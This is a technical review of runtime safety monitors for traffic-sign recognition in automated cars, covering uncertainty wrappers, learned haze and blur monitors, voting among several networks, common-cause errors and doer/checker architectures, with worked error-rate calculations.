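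The monitor of internal values failed badly under heavy noise, probably because it examines the values belonging to each runway the network has found. If the noise hides the runway completely, the monitor has nothing to examine and accepts the image. A missed road sign would also leave it with nothing to examine.

Dario and colleagues recommend using the monitors together because each caught errors the others missed, but they consider the resulting availability too low for a safety-critical system.

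*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check of the network's inner state. Developers first determine which internal features the network relies on for its answer. During operation, the monitor discards the answer if those features are absent, even if the image looks normal and the network's output appears confident. For road signs, the monitor would check that a reading of 80 rests on features of the digit 8 and not, for instance, on the colour of the background. It could catch an 80 based on the wrong features, but it would still accept a reading of 80 for a 30 sign on which a streak of dirt closes the open side of the 3, because the features of an 8 would then be present.

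## Monitors that estimate the chance of error from viewing conditions

Rain, darkness and blur make road signs harder to read. If developers know how often their network misreads signs in each of these conditions, the car can measure the current conditions and attach the matching error rate to every reading. Checking whether an image resembles the training data doesn't provide that rate, because a network may have been trained on thousands of rainy images and still make more mistakes in rain.

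Two research groups have built such monitors for road signs. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, developed the uncertainty wrapper, which gives an upper limit on the chance of error. Researchers at York and Oxford trained a second neural network to sort images into three levels of safety. Both monitors leave the sign classifier unchanged.

### The uncertainty wrapper

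Kläs and Sembach introduced the wrapper in 2019, using traffic sign recognition as an example. The wrapper treats the classifier as a closed box and adds a second model that receives information about the conditions. In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel illustrate it with a network that outputs "speed limit 50" in three situations, with coordinates in Mannheim and New York.

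| Place | Rain | Upper limit on the chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Mannheim | None | 0.2% |
| Mannheim | 7 mm per hour | 1.7% |
| New York | None | 100% |

The wrapper can distinguish these cases because it also receives the car's satellite position and a measurement from the rain sensor. New York is outside the region for which the developers built the system, and they have no test results from there, so the wrapper assigns the highest possible chance of error. In Mannheim, the 0.2% covers the errors that the network makes even in dry weather, and the rain raises the limit to 1.7%.

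*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) gives a reason to use a separate model to estimate a classifier's chance of error, although the classifier could in principle do this itself. The amount of rain does not help a network tell a 30 sign from an 80 sign, so the network tends to discard that information during training, even though it is useful for estimating how likely the answer is to be wrong.

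According to Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates*, the institute also worked with IAV, an automotive engineering company, to apply the wrapper to an existing AI component.

### From a decision tree to an upper bound

The wrapper sorts images with a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests such as "more than 5 mm of rain per hour" and then "strong motion blur". Each path through the tests ends in a group of images called a leaf. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how developers build the tree. They run the finished network on labelled images and record the conditions and whether each reading was correct. An algorithm then chooses the tests that best separate correct readings from wrong ones.

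Next, the developers sort a new set of labelled images with the finished tree and count the errors in each leaf. These images must represent the conditions in which the car will drive. None of them can be images used to build the tree, because the tree fits those too closely and the error counts would be too low.

Suppose 1,000 of the fresh images end up in the leaf for rain and strong blur, and the network misreads five of them. The observed error rate is 0.5%, but the network may have been lucky with this sample. The wrapper therefore uses an upper bound *u*, which the standard exact method finds by solving

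Σ C(*n*, *i*) *u*ⁱ (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − CL, summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *k*

Here *n* is the number of images, *k* is the number of errors, C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from *n*, and CL is the confidence level. The left side is the probability of getting *k* or fewer errors if the true error rate is *u*. At a confidence level of 99.9%, solving for *u* gives 1.6% for this leaf. If the true rate were any higher, the probability of getting five or fewer errors would be below 0.1%.

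| Images in the leaf | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.76% |

A leaf with few images gets a high bound even if the network made no errors in it. Adding more tests to the tree describes the conditions more precisely but leaves fewer images in each leaf, which raises the bounds.

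The same calculation can set a target for a whole test. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, take a network that must miss no more than 0.2% of stop signs, at 99.99% confidence. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, it has to miss fewer than 149. They then allow for driving outside the intended region, where they count every reading as a failure because nobody can test all possible images from elsewhere:

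chance of an unsafe error ≤ *p*(1 − *s*) + *s*

In this formula, *p* is the bound from the test and *s* is the share of use outside the region. If *s* is 0.05%, the test must establish a bound of 0.15% instead of 0.2%, which allows only about 105 misses. However, the target covers only errors that reach the car without a warning, so a monitor that flags some misses makes the target easier to meet.

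Engineers can read the tree and check whether its tests make sense, which is harder with a neural network. But the estimate can jump after a small change in conditions. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a camera that detects pedestrians, where a change in distance from 14.9 to 15.1 metres can put an image in a different leaf with a very different error rate. They tried five ways of smoothing these jumps. Averaging many trees was the most promising, but it made the estimates harder to interpret and slower to compute.

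### Combining ten images of one sign

A car photographs the same sign many times as it approaches. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) extended the wrapper to use these images together. They could not use the GTSRB test set because its images are out of order, so they divided the 1,307 image series in the training set among training, calibration and testing.

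The researchers added nine kinds of disturbance to the images, including rain, darkness, haze, backlight, motion blur and dirt on the sign or lens. They drew realistic combinations of these from German weather records and street locations. They applied 28 such combinations to each of the 392 test series and used ten consecutive images from each.

The network misread 7.89% of the single images. The researchers took a majority vote after each new image, with the most recent reading breaking ties. This lowered the average error rate over the ten positions to 5.57%, a reduction of about 29%. After the tenth image, the vote was wrong in 3.69% of cases. Part of that further drop comes from the sign looking larger as the car gets closer, which also makes single readings more accurate.

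If errors were independent, a 7.89% chance of error in each image would make a vote over ten images wrong only about 0.03% of the time, even if all the wrong readings agreed with each other. The vote was actually wrong in 3.69% of the series, more than 100 times as often, and in each of those series the network must have misread at least five of the ten images. Groß and colleagues explain that constant or slowly changing conditions lead to systematic mistakes. Voting helps with motion blur, which may affect one image but not the next, but it doesn't help with dirt on the sign, which is in every image and causes the same error again.

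This dependence also makes the chance of error after a vote difficult to calculate. Groß and colleagues compared several methods. The second column of the table shows what each would do with estimates of 2%, 10% and 5% for three successive images.

| Method | Combined estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the latest estimate | 5% | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Multiply the estimates | 0.01% | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
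| Take the lowest | 2% | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Take the highest | 10% | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Extended wrapper | Depends on its tree | 0.0356 | 0 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated chance of error and the result, which is 1 for a wrong reading and 0 for a correct one. A lower score is better. Overconfidence measures how far the estimates fall below the observed error rates. Multiplying the estimates is correct only if the errors are independent, and here it gave results that were much too low. Taking the highest estimate is safe but would make the car reject many correct readings.

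The extended wrapper gives its decision tree four more inputs: the share of readings that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different readings, and the summed certainty of the readings that agree. The share and the summed certainty alone were enough to reach the best score.

Most of the improvement in these scores came from comparing successive readings, and little came from the viewing conditions. Assigning the average error rate of 5.57% to every vote would have scored 0.0526. Using only the conditions in the latest image improved the score to 0.0498, and adding the agreement between images improved it to 0.0356.

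For 65.9% of the cases, the extended wrapper could give its lowest bound, an error rate of at most 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. If a car accepted only those readings, then out of 10,000 readings with 557 errors, it would accept 6,590, of which at most about 47 would be wrong. It would reject at least 91% of the errors but also around 30% of the correct readings, and only about 15% of the readings it rejected would be wrong. The researchers chose the test conditions to represent real driving in Germany, so a car there might reject a similar share of readings.

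The stated confidence is probably too high, because the bound treats every image as an independent trial. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 images in each leaf, but with ten images per approach, those might come from only 20 approaches to a sign. The 99.9% also applies to each leaf separately, and their tree could have up to 256 leaves. If each of 256 bounds had a 0.1% chance of being too low, there would be a 23% chance that at least one was.

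The test also didn't require tracking, because GTSRB already groups its images by physical sign. A car has to track each sign and clear the stored readings when a new one appears. If the tracker treats two nearby signs as one, readings from the old speed limit sign could outvote those from the new one.

### A second network that grades haze and blur

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, built the York and Oxford monitor. They used 4,110 GTSRB images of seven speed limits, from 30 to 120 km/h, which their classifier read with 98% accuracy. They chose haze and blur as the disturbances because fog, spray and grease on the lens all have such effects on an image. For haze, they mixed each pixel with a fixed colour:

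new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

A haze strength ε of 0 leaves the image unchanged, and an ε of 1 hides it completely. To add blur, the researchers replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. They applied every combination of five haze strengths and five blur strengths to each of the 4,110 images, which produced 102,750 images. They inspected the results and reduced the maximum strengths to keep the images realistic.

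They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each of the 25 sets and assigned every set to a safety level.

| Classifier's accuracy on the set | What the car does | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | Drives normally | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limits its top speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Stops or hands control to a person | 3 |

Finally, they trained a second network on 80% of the images to predict the level from a single image, and tested it on the rest. It predicted the right level for 92% of them. A monitor that always answered "drives normally" would have been right for 60%, so the network learned to recognise haze and blur.

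The 92% measures how often the monitor matched the researchers' labels, not how often it detected misread signs. The researchers gave every image in a set the same label, whether or not the classifier had read it correctly. In the undisturbed set, the classifier misread 2% of the images, or about 82, but these were also labelled "drives normally", so a monitor with 100% accuracy would have accepted all of them.

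The labels are also coarse near the thresholds. If the classifier is 72% accurate on a set, it misreads about 1,150 of the 4,110 images, yet the monitor should accept all 4,110. At 68%, it reads about 2,800 correctly, yet the monitor should flag all of them. These thresholds are only examples, and a carmaker would be unlikely to treat misreading three in ten speed signs as normal operation. Vardal and colleagues point out that moving the thresholds trades missed risks against false warnings, and that too many false warnings may lead people to ignore the monitor or turn it off.

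The test was easier than real driving in two ways. The researchers shuffled the images before dividing them into training and test sets, so the monitor was probably tested on many of the same photographs it had trained on, with a different amount of haze or blur. They also applied each disturbance evenly across the image, whereas real spray or dirt may cover only the digit that matters. The researchers list uneven disturbances as future work.

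### Misreadings in good conditions

Both monitors estimate how difficult an image is, but some misreadings occur in easy images. Suppose scene A, where the 30 sign is read as 80, and scene B, where the 80 sign is read correctly, both take place in Mannheim on a dry day. The York and Oxford monitor predicts normal operation for both, and the wrapper gives both readings the same 0.2% limit on the chance of error. That limit allows up to 20 wrong readings in 10,000, and the wrapper's output does not show which readings those are.

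Successive images do not help if the network reads the 30 sign as 80 in all ten. The readings then agree, and the extended wrapper gives its lowest estimate of the chance of error, just as it would for a real 80 sign.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a related error, in which a sign reader running on vehicle hardware mistook a large blue decorative board with white text for a direction sign, with 89% confidence. The system has separate filters for small and low-confidence detections, but neither could stop this error because the board was large and the confidence was high.

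The limit on the chance of error for given viewing conditions can also be too low for a particular reading. In a town where nearly all signs show 30, a reading of 80 is much more likely to be wrong than the average reading, but the wrapper would still report 0.2% unless its developers had included the reading itself among the factors in the tree.

### The fuzzy monitor and its false alarms

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* tests another monitor based on conditions. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, who developed it, addressed the jumps between groups by allowing an image to belong to a group to some degree:

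membership = 1 / (1 + *d*² / σ²)

Here *d* is the distance between the image's conditions and those typical of the group, and σ is the group's spread. An image at a distance of σ has a membership of 0.5. The monitor learned ten groups from weather, street type, time of day and image properties such as brightness and contrast. It classed two as unreliable, including very dark images of city streets on clear nights. The researchers excluded both groups from the conditions in which the system may operate, then tested the monitor on the remaining images.

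The test looked at missed cars in dashcam images, not road signs, but it compares the gain in safety with the loss of availability for several monitors that use the same conditions. The right-hand columns count only errors that could cause a collision with a stopped car ahead.

| Monitor | Safety gain, all errors | Availability cost, all errors | Safety gain, hazardous errors | Availability cost, hazardous errors |
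|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor reduced availability by far the least because it rarely raised an alarm. It caught about 4% of all errors and none of the hazardous ones. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract of a greater increase in safety than existing monitors provide. The neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous errors, but only by unnecessarily rejecting more than three quarters of all images.

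The numbers are rough. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the detector's error rate, which is the same for every monitor, but when all errors are counted the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475. The detector also made only about a dozen hazardous errors in some 2,300 images. The safest conclusion is that weather and brightness were a poor guide to which images contained a missed car. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the gain was low because they had already excluded the worst conditions, but the detector still made errors in about 40% of the remaining images.

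### What a car can do with an error estimate

An estimated chance of error between 0 and 1 gives the car more options than an alarm that is either on or off. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes four designs. The simplest replaces the perceived value with a safe default if the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. The second varies the threshold with the situation. The other two receive the chance of error for every possible value and choose a value that is safe enough, one using a fixed threshold and the other a varying one.

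They simulated the designs on a lorry following another one. The distance the follower needs depends on how much grip the leader has, because a leader with more grip can stop sooner. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, always assuming that the leader had maximum grip required an average distance of 14.7 metres. A fixed threshold reduced this to 12.6 metres and a changing one to 12.3 metres. Choosing from the whole range of values reduced these to 10.6 and 10.4 metres.

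A car can choose its speed in a similar way. Suppose it estimates a 97% chance that a sign shows 80, a 2% chance that it shows 50 and a 1% chance that it shows 30. At 80 km/h it would have a 3% chance of exceeding the real limit, and at 50 km/h a 1% chance. If the car accepts a risk of up to 1.5%, it drives at 50. But while lorries in a platoon can always increase the distance between them, a car that slows to 50 on a fast road may be hit from behind.

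The uncertainty wrapper estimates only the chance that a reading is wrong, so it does not supply such a distribution. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, for example "30 or 80". Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, found that the wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single readings, while combining the two methods gave the best sets. For a car in a town, "30 or 80" would be more useful than "80, with an error rate of up to 1.7%", because it shows that the limit could be 30, which would make driving at 80 dangerous.

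With only a single error rate, the car can still weigh the consequences. Let *H* be the harm from accepting a wrong reading, *D* the cost of rejecting a correct one, and *u* the chance of error. Accepting is the better choice if

*u* × *H* < (1 − *u*) × *D*, which means *u* < *D* / (*H* + *D*)

If accelerating from 30 to 80 by mistake is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the threshold is about 1%. The car would accept the reading in dry weather, where the limit on the chance of error is 0.2%, and reject it in rain, where that limit is 1.7%. If the new speed limit is 80 and the old one was 70, an error might be only five times as bad as a delay. The threshold would then be 17%, and the car could accept the reading in both cases. Groß and colleagues warn that ISO 26262 restricts this approach, because engineers must not divide driving into situations so narrow that each one seems to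 need less protection.

A car can also slow down to collect more evidence, which is the purpose of the middle level in the York and Oxford monitor. At ten frames a second, a sign legible over 40 metres appears in 18 images at 80 km/h and in about 29 at 50 km/h. The extra images help only with errors that vary from frame to frame.

Groß and colleagues set far stricter thresholds in the lorry simulation than in these examples, accepting a chance of error of one in 100,000 while a driver supervised the system and one in a million otherwise. The lowest limit that the extended wrapper achieved on road signs, 0.72%, is 720 times the more lenient threshold. To show with 99.9% confidence that the error rate for a single leaf is at most one in 100,000, developers would need about 690,000 independent images from that leaf with no misreadings.

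## Several networks reading the same sign

No road sign reader described so far comes close to one error in 100,000 readings, but two networks could reach that rate together if the car acted only on readings they agreed on. If each network misread one sign in 316 and their errors were independent, both would be wrong at about one sign in 100,000, because 316 × 316 is roughly 100,000.

Engineers used this idea long before applying it to neural networks. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voting step compares the results. Gao and colleagues, whose networks often read a 20 sign as 70, applied the approach to road signs.

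### Three networks and four ways to vote

The system runs three networks side by side: AlexNet (2012), VGG16 (2014) and EfficientNetB0 (2019). They differ in architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of their layers. The researchers trained each one separately, but on the same GTSRB images, and all three receive the same picture of the sign. If the training set has no images of a 30 speed-limit sign in low sun, none of the three has learned from one. Developers can make the networks differ further by training them on different images or connecting them to different cameras.

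| Voting rule | How it chooses a class |
|---|---|
| Majority | At least two of the three networks must choose it |
| Weighted | Each network's vote counts according to its weight |
| Simple soft | The rule adds up the networks' confidence scores for each class |
| Weighted soft | The rule multiplies the scores by the weights before adding them |

The weights come from the failure analysis mentioned earlier, which assigns one of three severity levels to every possible confusion. Mistaking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign is level 0, because the driver should be careful either way. Level 1 is for errors with minor effects, and level 2 is for those that may cause a serious accident, such as reading a 30 sign as 80.

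The levels depend on the direction of the error. Reading 30 as 50 is level 2, but reading 50 as 30 is level 1. Reading 80 as 30 is also level 2, so a large error towards a lower limit counts as dangerous. These levels are the researchers' judgement and do not vary with traffic.

A level 2 error scores 10 points, a level 1 error scores 1 and a level 0 error scores nothing. A network's risk score is its average number of points per image. EfficientNetB0 made 17 level 2 errors and 27 level 1 errors on 6,315 images, so its risk score is (170 + 27) / 6,315 = 0.031. Each network's weight is inversely proportional to its risk score, which gave EfficientNetB0 a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126. The researchers calculated the weights on one half of the GTSRB test set and measured the results on the other.

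Since EfficientNetB0's weight of 0.573 is more than half the total, it decides every weighted vote, even when the other two networks agree on a different answer. The weighted rule is therefore the same as using EfficientNetB0 alone. In a second random split of the images, the weighted rule and EfficientNetB0 had identical accuracy and error counts.

Soft voting lets the other networks prevail when EfficientNetB0 is unsure. Suppose the three networks give these scores (invented here) to a 30 sign:

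| Network | Weight | Score for 30 | Score for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.573 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| VGG16 | 0.301 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| AlexNet | 0.126 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Weighted total | | 0.59 | 0.36 |

The weighted soft vote is correctly 30, although EfficientNetB0 read the sign as 80. But a single confident misreading can still decide the result. If EfficientNetB0 had given 80 a score of 0.97 and 30 a score of 0.02, the totals would be 0.60 for 80 and 0.37 for 30, and the vote would be wrong.

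### What voting gained

| System | Accuracy | Level 2 errors | Level 1 errors | Level 2 errors, second split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 | 33 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 | 16 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 | 16 |
| Simple soft vote | 98.32% | 14 | 47 | 15 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 14 |

Majority voting did worse than the best single network, with about 134 errors against 118, and made just as many dangerous errors. Weighted soft voting made about 101 errors and cut the dangerous ones from 17 to 11, but in the second split it cut them only from 16 to 14. GTSRB has 30 images of each physical sign, so a difference of six images could come from a single sign. The results favour weighted soft voting, but they are weak evidence that it makes a car much safer.

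VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 each made no level 2 errors on their own on ArTS, a second set of road signs, so voting had no such errors to reduce.

Part of the problem with majority voting was its tie-break. When all three networks gave different answers, the system used AlexNet's, although AlexNet was the least accurate. In another experiment, the researchers prompted the language model GPT-4o for voting weights, and it returned 0.419 for EfficientNetB0, 0.375 for VGG16 and 0.206 for AlexNet. Any two of these weights outweigh the third, so the weighted vote is a majority vote in which EfficientNetB0 breaks the ties. It reached 98.24% accuracy and classified about 23 more images correctly than the vote with AlexNet as the tie-breaker.

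The three networks must therefore have each given a different answer on at least 23 images. At least two of them must have been wrong on each of those images, which was a good reason to raise an alarm, but the voting system produced an answer instead.

### Disagreement and agreement

Voting tries to correct an error, while a monitor can simply reject the reading. The difference matters for a 30 sign:

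| Three readings | Majority vote | Alarm on any disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 80 | Correct | Yes |
| 30, 50, 80 | No majority | Yes |
| 30, 80, 80 | Wrong | Yes |
| 80, 80, 80 | Wrong | No |

If one network reads a sign as 80 and another reads it as 30, the monitor can conclude that at least one is wrong, which it could not do from a single output of 80. But it cannot conclude that networks are right because they agree. Three readings of 80 may come from an 80 sign or from a 30 sign that misleads all three networks.

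A weak second network takes little compute to run, but if every disagreement raises an alarm, its mistakes cause false alarms. AlexNet misread about 368 of the 6,315 images and EfficientNetB0 about 118, so on at least 250 images AlexNet was wrong and EfficientNetB0 was right. Using AlexNet to check EfficientNetB0 would therefore reject at least 4% of the better network's correct readings.

### When networks make the same mistake

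A common-cause error is one that several components make together because they share a weakness. An invented example shows how much it matters. Three networks each misread 2% of 10,000 signs. In the first case their errors are independent, so the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%

In the second case, all three networks misread the same 1% of signs, perhaps because dirt closes the open side of a 3. Each network also misreads another 1%, independently of the others. At least two networks are then wrong on about 1.03% of signs, nearly nine times as many as in the first case, although each network is as accurate as before.

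| Out of 10,000 signs | Independent errors | 1% of signs mislead all three |
|---|---|---|
| Misreadings by the first network | 200 | 200 |
| Signs that at least two networks misread | 12 | 103 |
| First network's misreadings caught by an alarm on any disagreement | about 200 | about 100 |
| First network's correct readings rejected | about 388 | about 197 |

The table assumes that when a sign misleads all three networks, they choose the same wrong class. Two wrong networks outvote the third only if they agree. If one reads a 30 sign as 50 and the other as 80, there is no majority. With eight speed limits and wrong answers spread evenly over the other seven, two independent errors would match only one time in seven, so about two of the 12 double errors would win the vote. A shared cause makes matching answers much more likely, because a closed 3 looks like an 8 to every network.

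The experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that real errors are far from independent. Given the three error rates, independent networks would have been wrong together on about 19 images. Majority voting made about 134 errors, and each of these required at least two wrong networks. The researchers did not publish the correlation between the networks' errors, but these figures imply that at least one pair had a correlation of about 0.2 or more. (A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the networks always err together.)

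Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured the correlation directly. They varied the training data, the architecture and the starting values of their networks, and even the most diverse ones had a correlation close to 0.60. Their images showed handwritten characters and everyday objects instead of road signs, so the figure may not carry over. If two networks each have an error rate *p* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

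*p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two networks each misread 2% of signs and their errors have a correlation of 0.60, both misread the same sign 1.2% of the time, 30 times as often as if their errors were independent.

The researchers also used special training goals to reduce the correlation. These brought the average to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but the networks still did not achieve the benefit that independence would bring.

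Attackers can deliberately create a common cause of error. Gao and colleagues altered the test images with projected gradient descent, a method that changes the pixels in many small steps to push a network towards a wrong answer. At the weaker of two attack strengths, the majority vote got 38% of the images wrong, and at least two networks were wrong on each of those images. The weighted soft vote avoided most of the dangerous confusions, making 48 level 2 errors compared with 338 for the majority vote, but it misread about as many signs overall.

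### Why independence is so attractive

Carmakers could prove safety with far less test data if the networks' errors were independent. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that a sign reader makes at most one dangerous error in a million readings, they would need about three million test images without a single such error. By the formula of Gottschalk and colleagues, two independent networks would each need an error rate below one in 1,000, which can be demonstrated with about 3,700 error-free images per network. But the calculation is valid only if carmakers can also show that the networks rarely fail together, which requires data as well.

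BMW used similar arithmetic to explain the safety case for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example in which a camera, a lidar and a radar look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, the researchers set the failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails with a probability of about 1.1 in 100,000. Without that assumption, the same estimate would take about 100,000 encounters with no failures.

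Werling and colleagues assume independence only "in this first analysis", and they justify it by the different physical principles of the three sensors. That argument is reasonable for a pedestrian, who reflects light, laser pulses and radio waves. Three networks that read the same camera image do not differ in this way. A survey, *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019), calls for a rigorous argument that no situation the car operates in will make all versions fail.

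### What comparisons can identify

Noticing that networks disagree is easier than determining which one is wrong. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) worked out the limits of comparing outputs to find faults, adapting a 1960s theory about groups of computers that test one another.

In their model, each part of a perception system, or module, may test others. A test passes if two outputs are consistent and fails if they are not. A correct module always gives the right test result, but the result from a faulty module may be right or wrong. The system is *t*-diagnosable if the pattern of passes and failures always identifies every faulty module, provided that no more than *t* are faulty. With *n* modules, this requires

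*n* ≥ 2*t* + 1

Each module must also be tested by at least *t* others, and a third condition requires large groups to test enough modules outside the group. If several sign readers all compare their readings with one another, only the first condition restricts them.

| Number of sign readers | Wrong readers that comparison can always identify |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 |

When two networks read the same sign differently, the monitor cannot tell which one is wrong. Comparing a camera with a map has the same limit. With three networks, the monitor is guaranteed to identify the faulty one only if no more than one misreads the sign. If two of them misread a 30 sign as 80, the monitor receives 80, 80 and 30, which is exactly what it would receive at a real 80 sign with one misreading. It would then identify the only correct network as the faulty one. Antonante and colleagues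 say the main difficulty is that several wrong modules can be consistent with each other.

Adding modules does not help much if they test each other poorly. In one example from the research, a system of 11 modules determines a car's position from satellite navigation, cameras, lidar, a map and motion sensors. A system with 11 modules could identify five faults, but because of the way the tests connect these modules, this one is only guaranteed to identify one.

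Comparing outputs over time can raise the number of faults a system can identify. In another example, three modules each produce an output at three successive moments. From the outputs at a single moment, the system can identify one fault. With tests between moments as well, it can identify three faulty outputs among the nine. For road signs, these tests would compare readings from successive frames.

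A sign that misleads two of the three networks in every frame defeats this approach too. In three frames, six of the nine readings would be wrong, but the condition above allows a system with nine outputs to identify at most four wrong ones. Adding frames doesn't help, because two thirds of the readings would still be wrong. The method works best for brief errors, such as a reflection that affects one network in one frame.

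### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems, has built redundancy into its design for automated driving. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, explained how it works in a 2024 lecture. In their slides, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, they start with a car that uses a camera, a radar and a lidar to follow another vehicle. If the sensors disagree about whether to brake hard, the car goes with the majority. Braking whenever any one sensor indicates it should would triple the probability of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025).

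Three systems always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, but they may produce three different answers about where the lane runs. Mobileye therefore assigns them different roles. The primary system outputs an answer, such as the course of the lane or a path for the car, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the answer from the third system, the fallback.

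One failure alone cannot produce a wrong result here. If the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback takes over. If the guardian wrongly rejects a good answer, the fallback still supplies another good one. With independent failures of probability ε in each system, the chance of a wrong result is

3ε² − 2ε³

This failure probability is the same as for a majority vote of three, again 0.12% at the 2% error rate from the earlier example. Mobileye's theorem also assumes independent failures.

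Mobileye's two main examples, braking and lane position, concern where things are and how they move. Radar and lidar measure this well, so they can be used to check the camera, but they are of little use for reading a speed limit. Radar waves bounce off a sign's metal plate the same way whether it shows 30 or 80. Lidar records how strongly each point reflects as well as its distance, but the points are far apart. With a spacing of 0.1 degrees, they are about 7 cm apart at 40 metres, so a 60 cm sign gets a grid of roughly nine by nine points, which is very few for telling a 3 from an 8.

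Mobileye's *True Redundancy* nevertheless describes two channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, that each sense "all elements of the environment". That may be true of vehicles, pedestrians and kerbs, but it is hard to see how radar and lidar could read a number on a sign. Mobileye's product portfolio (2024) lists "vision-only" compliance with the EU's speed assistance rules, and a more advanced package that automatically adjusts the car's speed to traffic signs. The vision-only version, at least, depends on the cameras for the speed limit.

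The scheme could still work for signs with other components in the three roles. The guardian only has to judge whether 80 is a valid answer, and it could use a map or a second camera to do so. The fallback role is harder to fill, because the fallback must supply its own limit when the guardian rejects the first one. If a designer gave all three roles to networks that read the same camera image, the scheme would miss the misreadings of the 1% of signs that mislead all three in the invented example. The primary would read 80, the guardian would confirm it, and the car would never consult the fallback.

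## Architectures that pair the network with an independent checker

Three networks that read the same camera image can make the same mistake, and none of them is simple enough for an engineer to prove correct. Another approach leaves the difficult task to one complex system and adds a much simpler component that engineers can verify. This component only has to recognise a dangerous plan and have a safe alternative, so it doesn't have to drive well.

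Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, introduced this idea for control systems under the name Simplex. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup controller and a rule for switching between them. The backup takes over when the system approaches an unsafe region. If the backup can only brake, it must take over while the car still has room to stop.

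### Doer, checker and fallback

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this structure in an automated car. The doer is the normal driving system, which perceives the surroundings and proposes a trajectory. The checker runs in parallel and examines the doer's intermediate and final outputs. A selector then passes on the proposed trajectory, rejects it or switches to the fallback, which brings the car to a state of minimal risk.

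The checker either allows each proposal or intervenes. If the doer misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80, it proposes accelerating to 80 km/h, and the checker allows this unless it breaks one of the checker's rules. Whether the checker catches the misreading therefore depends on its rules and on where it gets the facts to apply them.

Engineers have difficulty measuring how often a checker decides correctly. Later recordings can show whether a plan it allowed was dangerous. But when the checker intervenes, the car never carries out the plan, and a safe stop doesn't prove that the car needed to brake, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the intervention.

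In an example by Salako and Muhammad, a checker makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed ones, which are the more dangerous error. If the log recorded only that four decisions were wrong, an assessor could not rule out that all four were missed interventions, twice the true number. The researchers show that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

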